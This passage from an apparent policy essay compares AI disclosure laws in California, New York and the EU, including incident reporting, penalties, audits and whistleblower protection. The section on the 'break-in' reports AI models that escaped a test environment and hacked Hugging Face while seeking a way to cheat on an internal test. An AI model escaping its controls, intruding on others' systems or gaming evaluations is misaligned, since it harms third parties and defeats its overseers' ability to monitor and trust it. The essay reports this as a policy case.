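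All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are at immediate risk, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so smaller ones must report but don't face that fine.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. An office in the state's Department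 of Financial Services will administer the law, and the attorney general can also enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that large developers will help pay for the oversight.

The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission could fine these providers from August 2026, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

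| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
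| EU | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act also requires companies whose software generates pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output so that other software can detect that it is AI-generated. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did, but this rule doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes a deepfake at home for private reasons may therefore not have to disclose it.

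### Who is still outside

California's SB 53 covers some companies that have disclosed little voluntarily. xAI tied for last place in the 2025 Transparency Index and did not sign the White House commitments in 2023 or 2024. The law counts affiliates' revenue, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which takes in far more than the law's cutoff of $500 million a year. If xAI trains a model above the computing threshold, it must produce the same documents as Anthropic.

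It is harder to check who has crossed that threshold, because the largest developers disclose especially little about their computing power use. A secretive company may therefore be the hardest to identify as covered. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them.

The legislature exempted small developers from most of SB 53 to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the law's text that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up some of its abilities at much lower cost, so the computing power used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous such a model is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect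 but necessary, and mentions the number of users as another possible measure. A threshold based on users would catch a popular image generator that takes little computing power to train.

SB 53 would still require little disclosure about that image generator, because fake intimate images don't meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people they harm. The definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

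California doesn't exempt open-weight developers, and it counts publishing a model as deploying it. But developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and they will discover very few when their models run on other people's computers. Someone who downloads such a model and strips out its safeguards generally doesn't count as a frontier developer, because the original company did most of the computing used to train it. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

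Disclosure laws can cover foreign developers on paper. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market. Collecting a fine from a company with no offices or customers in the jurisdiction would be harder. A company can also keep its model out of the market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that frontier companies have sometimes released new models late there, or not at all, though they may have had other reasons. A strict law would not keep out an open-weight model. If it kept out a secretive developer's commercial model, local users would be somewhat safer, but officials would know no more about the model.

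Models that a company uses only internally are a partial exception. California requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. But large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Officials should therefore learn more about internal models than they would from any voluntary scheme described so far, though the public learns nothing new.

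### The break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lawmakers had this kind of event in mind when they wrote about AI evading control. Yet California said it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

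This is unsurprising given the text of the law, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

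Late amendments narrowed the bill. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The amendments left near misses to voluntary reporting. There was a case for narrowing the list, since hospital staff reported clearly defined events such as falls much more reliably than ambiguous ones.

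SB 53 hadn't required OpenAI to disclose the hack, but once the company did, state attorneys general acted under other laws. In August, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena demands more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

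OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August to strengthen it. It wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Monitoring would help detect incidents that developers don't notice, which a duty to report can't do by itself. It would also be expensive. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, suggested that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs. OpenAI may therefore gain from the stricter rule, though this doesn't make the rule a bad idea.

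*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### A voluntary way to obey a compulsory rule

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, mixes voluntary and compulsory disclosure. The AI Act sets duties in general terms, and the Code describes specific ways to meet them. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but must meet the Act's duties either way.

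The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for developers of models with systemic risk. Signatories promise, among other things, to describe how they intend a model to behave. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for most other harms. Unlike California's law, the Code requires signatories to report such a breach even if no one was injured.

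Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories, in August 2025.

Companies aren't fined for refusing to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets its duties, and the Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Suppose following the Code costs a developer $10 million and proving compliance another way costs $14 million. The developer will sign unless it would pay more than $4 million to avoid something in the Code. Refusal therefore shows that the developer strongly dislikes some provision, but not that its models are dangerous. xAI signed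 only the safety chapter, which suggests that its main objections were to other parts of the Code.

The Paris Call isn't backed by legal duties, so a company that doesn't sign owes its signatories nothing. By contrast, if Meta puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, it has the same legal duties as Google. The rules therefore cover the same share of risk even if the Code loses signatories. Those losses mainly make the Commission's job harder, because officials then have to assess each company's own compliance method.

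This design could also help when a careless company signs the Code to look responsible. The signature gives officials a detailed list of promises to compare with the company's conduct, and they can demand documents and impose fines. It is uncertain whether they will use these powers, since the Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August.

SB 53 mixes the two in another way, because each large developer writes its own framework and the state can penalise it for not complying. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. Singer and colleagues treat how detailed frameworks should be as one of California's main choices. If the state accepts vague frameworks, its mandate could produce documents much like the empty safety fields in many model cards.

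### The price of hiding something

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion has a bad test result that the law requires it to publish. It thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out if it hides the result. A maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, with an expected cost of $150 million.

What matters is how these amounts compare with the cost of honesty. Suppose publishing the result would lose the developer $20 million in sales, and that it would lose the same sales, as well as paying the fine, if someone exposed it. With D for the lost sales, F for the fine and p for the chance of exposure, hiding the result is cheaper if

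p(D + F) < D

| Fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance of exposure | Chance of exposure above which hiding no longer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | 95% |
| $3 million | $0.3 million | 87% |
| $1.5 billion | $150 million | 1.3% |

California's penalty is so small compared with the lost sales that it barely affects the decision. Even a company that committed ten violations at once would face a penalty of at most $10 million.

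The EU figure is also a maximum, and regulators rarely start by imposing it. A large maximum fine works much like a small one if developers don't expect to pay it. If the developer expected a fine of 1% of the maximum, or $15 million, hiding would save it money on average unless the chance of exposure was above 57%.

Fines for withholding results don't help if a developer never ran the tests, and a duty to publish bad results can discourage developers from testing. Fines are also less of a deterrent to a company that is about to run out of money, since it can't pay them.

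The chance that a violation in California will be exposed is hard to estimate. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These are more likely to expose a famous company with thousands of employees than an obscure one with 30.

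### The enforcement gap

Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what anyone makes them disclose accurately. Their main AI example is another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of the data used to train generative AI. It prescribes no standard format and names no agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

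AB 2013 also gives the worst offenders the most reason to disobey. A developer that used only licensed data loses little by disclosing it, but one that trained on pirated books would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it for copyright infringement. Shen and colleagues argue that such a developer may rationally prefer the small penalty for not complying. The developers who comply may therefore still be an adversely selected group, even though the law is compulsory.

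Checking the summaries is also difficult. An outsider who can only ask a model questions can't reliably tell what was in its training data, because a model may have learned from a book without repeating a passage from it. Some claims, such as how much a company paid the people who labelled its data, can't be checked by examining the model at all.

People often propose "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues examine how well food labels work. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Competitors can sue each other, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when Coca-Cola exaggerated how much pomegranate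 was in one of its drinks, but they have no reason to expose a practice they share.

Even so, the salad dressings highest in fat lost sales once every bottle had to carry a label, so shoppers almost certainly learned something from the labels. Compulsory labels made companies that had stayed silent disclose information, although nobody checked much of it.

Companies can also obey a rule in ways that make the information worthless. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame, more of them began listing it, because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly warn that every model might help with every kind of attack. It would hide no dangers, but readers couldn't tell which warnings to take seriously.

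### What restaurant grades changed

Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in 1998. Jin and Leslie's 2003 study found that diners responded to the grades, inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was a favourite example of how disclosure can make people safer.

In 2019 Daniel Ho and two co-authors found that the health finding didn't hold up when they used better data on hospital admissions and other reported illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. Other counties in Southern California, which hadn't changed how they graded restaurants, showed the same apparent benefit.

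This criticism suggests that the study probably didn't show that a compulsory label kept people out of hospital, although it seemed to. Diners may well still have used the grades to choose where to eat, and restaurants may have become cleaner in ways that inspectors reward but that don't prevent much disease.

The comparison suggests measuring coverage and harm separately for AI. In Maricopa County, 42% of restaurant inspections led to no posted grade. Requiring every restaurant to post a grade would close that gap, but it wouldn't fix a grade that measures the wrong thing. SB 53 could likewise get every large developer to publish a framework without making any of their models safer. The law also arrived while developers were responding to break-ins, lawsuits and pressure from Washington, so researchers will struggle to tell which of these caused any improvement.

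Enforcing disclosure rules also takes inspectors' time. Shen and colleagues, citing Ho's work on restaurant grading, warn that it can divert resources from investigating more serious misconduct. An AI office with ten investigators would have to choose between pursuing missing paragraphs in system cards and investigating the next case like Hugging Face.

### Matching remedies to the missing information

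The best remedy depends on why the information is missing.

| Remedy | Where it helps most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score silence as failure | Developers that benefit when customers assume the average | Developers whose customers ignore the score |
| Require disclosure for contracts or insurance | Developers that see no benefit in joining | Developers that want neither |
| Random audits | Selective disclosure and joining for cover | Developers outside the auditor's reach |
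| Confidential reporting | Fear of rivals, customers and lawsuits | Incidents and dangers that nobody has noticed |
| Whistleblower protection | Facts that a company knows and hides | Tests that nobody ran |

Scoring silence as failure is the easiest option. A government buyer or a rating organisation gives zero for every unanswered question, so customers don't have to work out what silence means. The Transparency Index already does something like this. But some developers may stay silent for innocent reasons, as the clean restaurants in Maricopa County did. A fairer rule would also give credit to a developer that had shown the information to an independent reviewer.

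Conditions on contracts and insurance can reach developers that the law can't. A state may be unable to fine a foreign open-weight developer, but it can refuse to buy any product built on a model without a safety report. The companies that build those products would then press the developer for a report or switch to another model, though these conditions wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads the model.

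Random audits make fines more effective because they raise the chance of exposure. In the example above, a $1.5 billion fine made hiding a result unprofitable once the chance of exposure reached 1.3%. If an audit always found the hidden result, auditing one disclosure in 50 would be enough. If audits found it half the time, auditors would have to check about one in 38. With California's $1 million penalty, they would have to audit every disclosure and miss almost nothing. Random selection also matters because audits that follow complaints will mostly catch companies that already attract attention.

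Neither California's law nor New York's requires third-party audits. SB 53 only makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors, and New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the final version. California lawmakers now want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December, including AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". An auditor who works inside a company sees far more than one who reads its published documents, but may become reluctant to criticise colleagues. Moving auditors between companies every year or two would reduce that risk.

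SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out names. Confidentiality should make developers more willing to report than if every incident became public immediately, but it leaves customers, insurers and researchers with little information.

Whistleblowers can reveal what audits miss, because they know where to look. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or to managers with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month. But the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on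 another team who happens to find a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. According to CSIS, the RAISE Act has no such protections.

These remedies work better together. A whistleblower can tell auditors which documents to ask for, and a developer facing an audit has more reason to report a problem through the confidential channel before someone else does. None of these remedies can produce results for tests that nobody ran, so officials would also have to require some tests.

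### Small firms, secrets and compelled speech

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies. If preparing the documents costs $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of it, and one with $10 million spends 20%. Shen and colleagues warn against rules that overburden small companies without changing what large ones do.

California set a revenue threshold, which protects start-ups, including reckless ones with powerful models. Lawmakers could instead keep the paperwork light for small developers and make them liable for failing to report serious incidents. This duty would create almost no work for developers that have had no incidents. The state could also pay for outside tests of small developers' most capable models, which would produce better information than a form filled in by an overworked founder.

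Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because a detailed disclosure can help competitors and attackers. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, since investigators can later check whether a redaction protected a real secret or hid something embarrassing. But the developer first decides what to redact, and nobody routinely reviews that decision. A company with a weak safeguard could therefore withhold the details by truthfully saying that publishing them would help attackers.

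In the United States, companies can also object to mandatory disclosure as compelled speech, which the First Amendment limits. Courts are generally more willing to let the government require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product than opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

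A duty to disclose narrow facts, such as the date of an incident or the score on a named test, would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a duty to publish an assessment of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Such an assessment involves much more judgement, and a developer might argue that the state can't make it publish one. Auditors could also check narrow facts more easily. But a duty limited to them would miss more, since no legislator can list in advance every fact that will turn out to matter.
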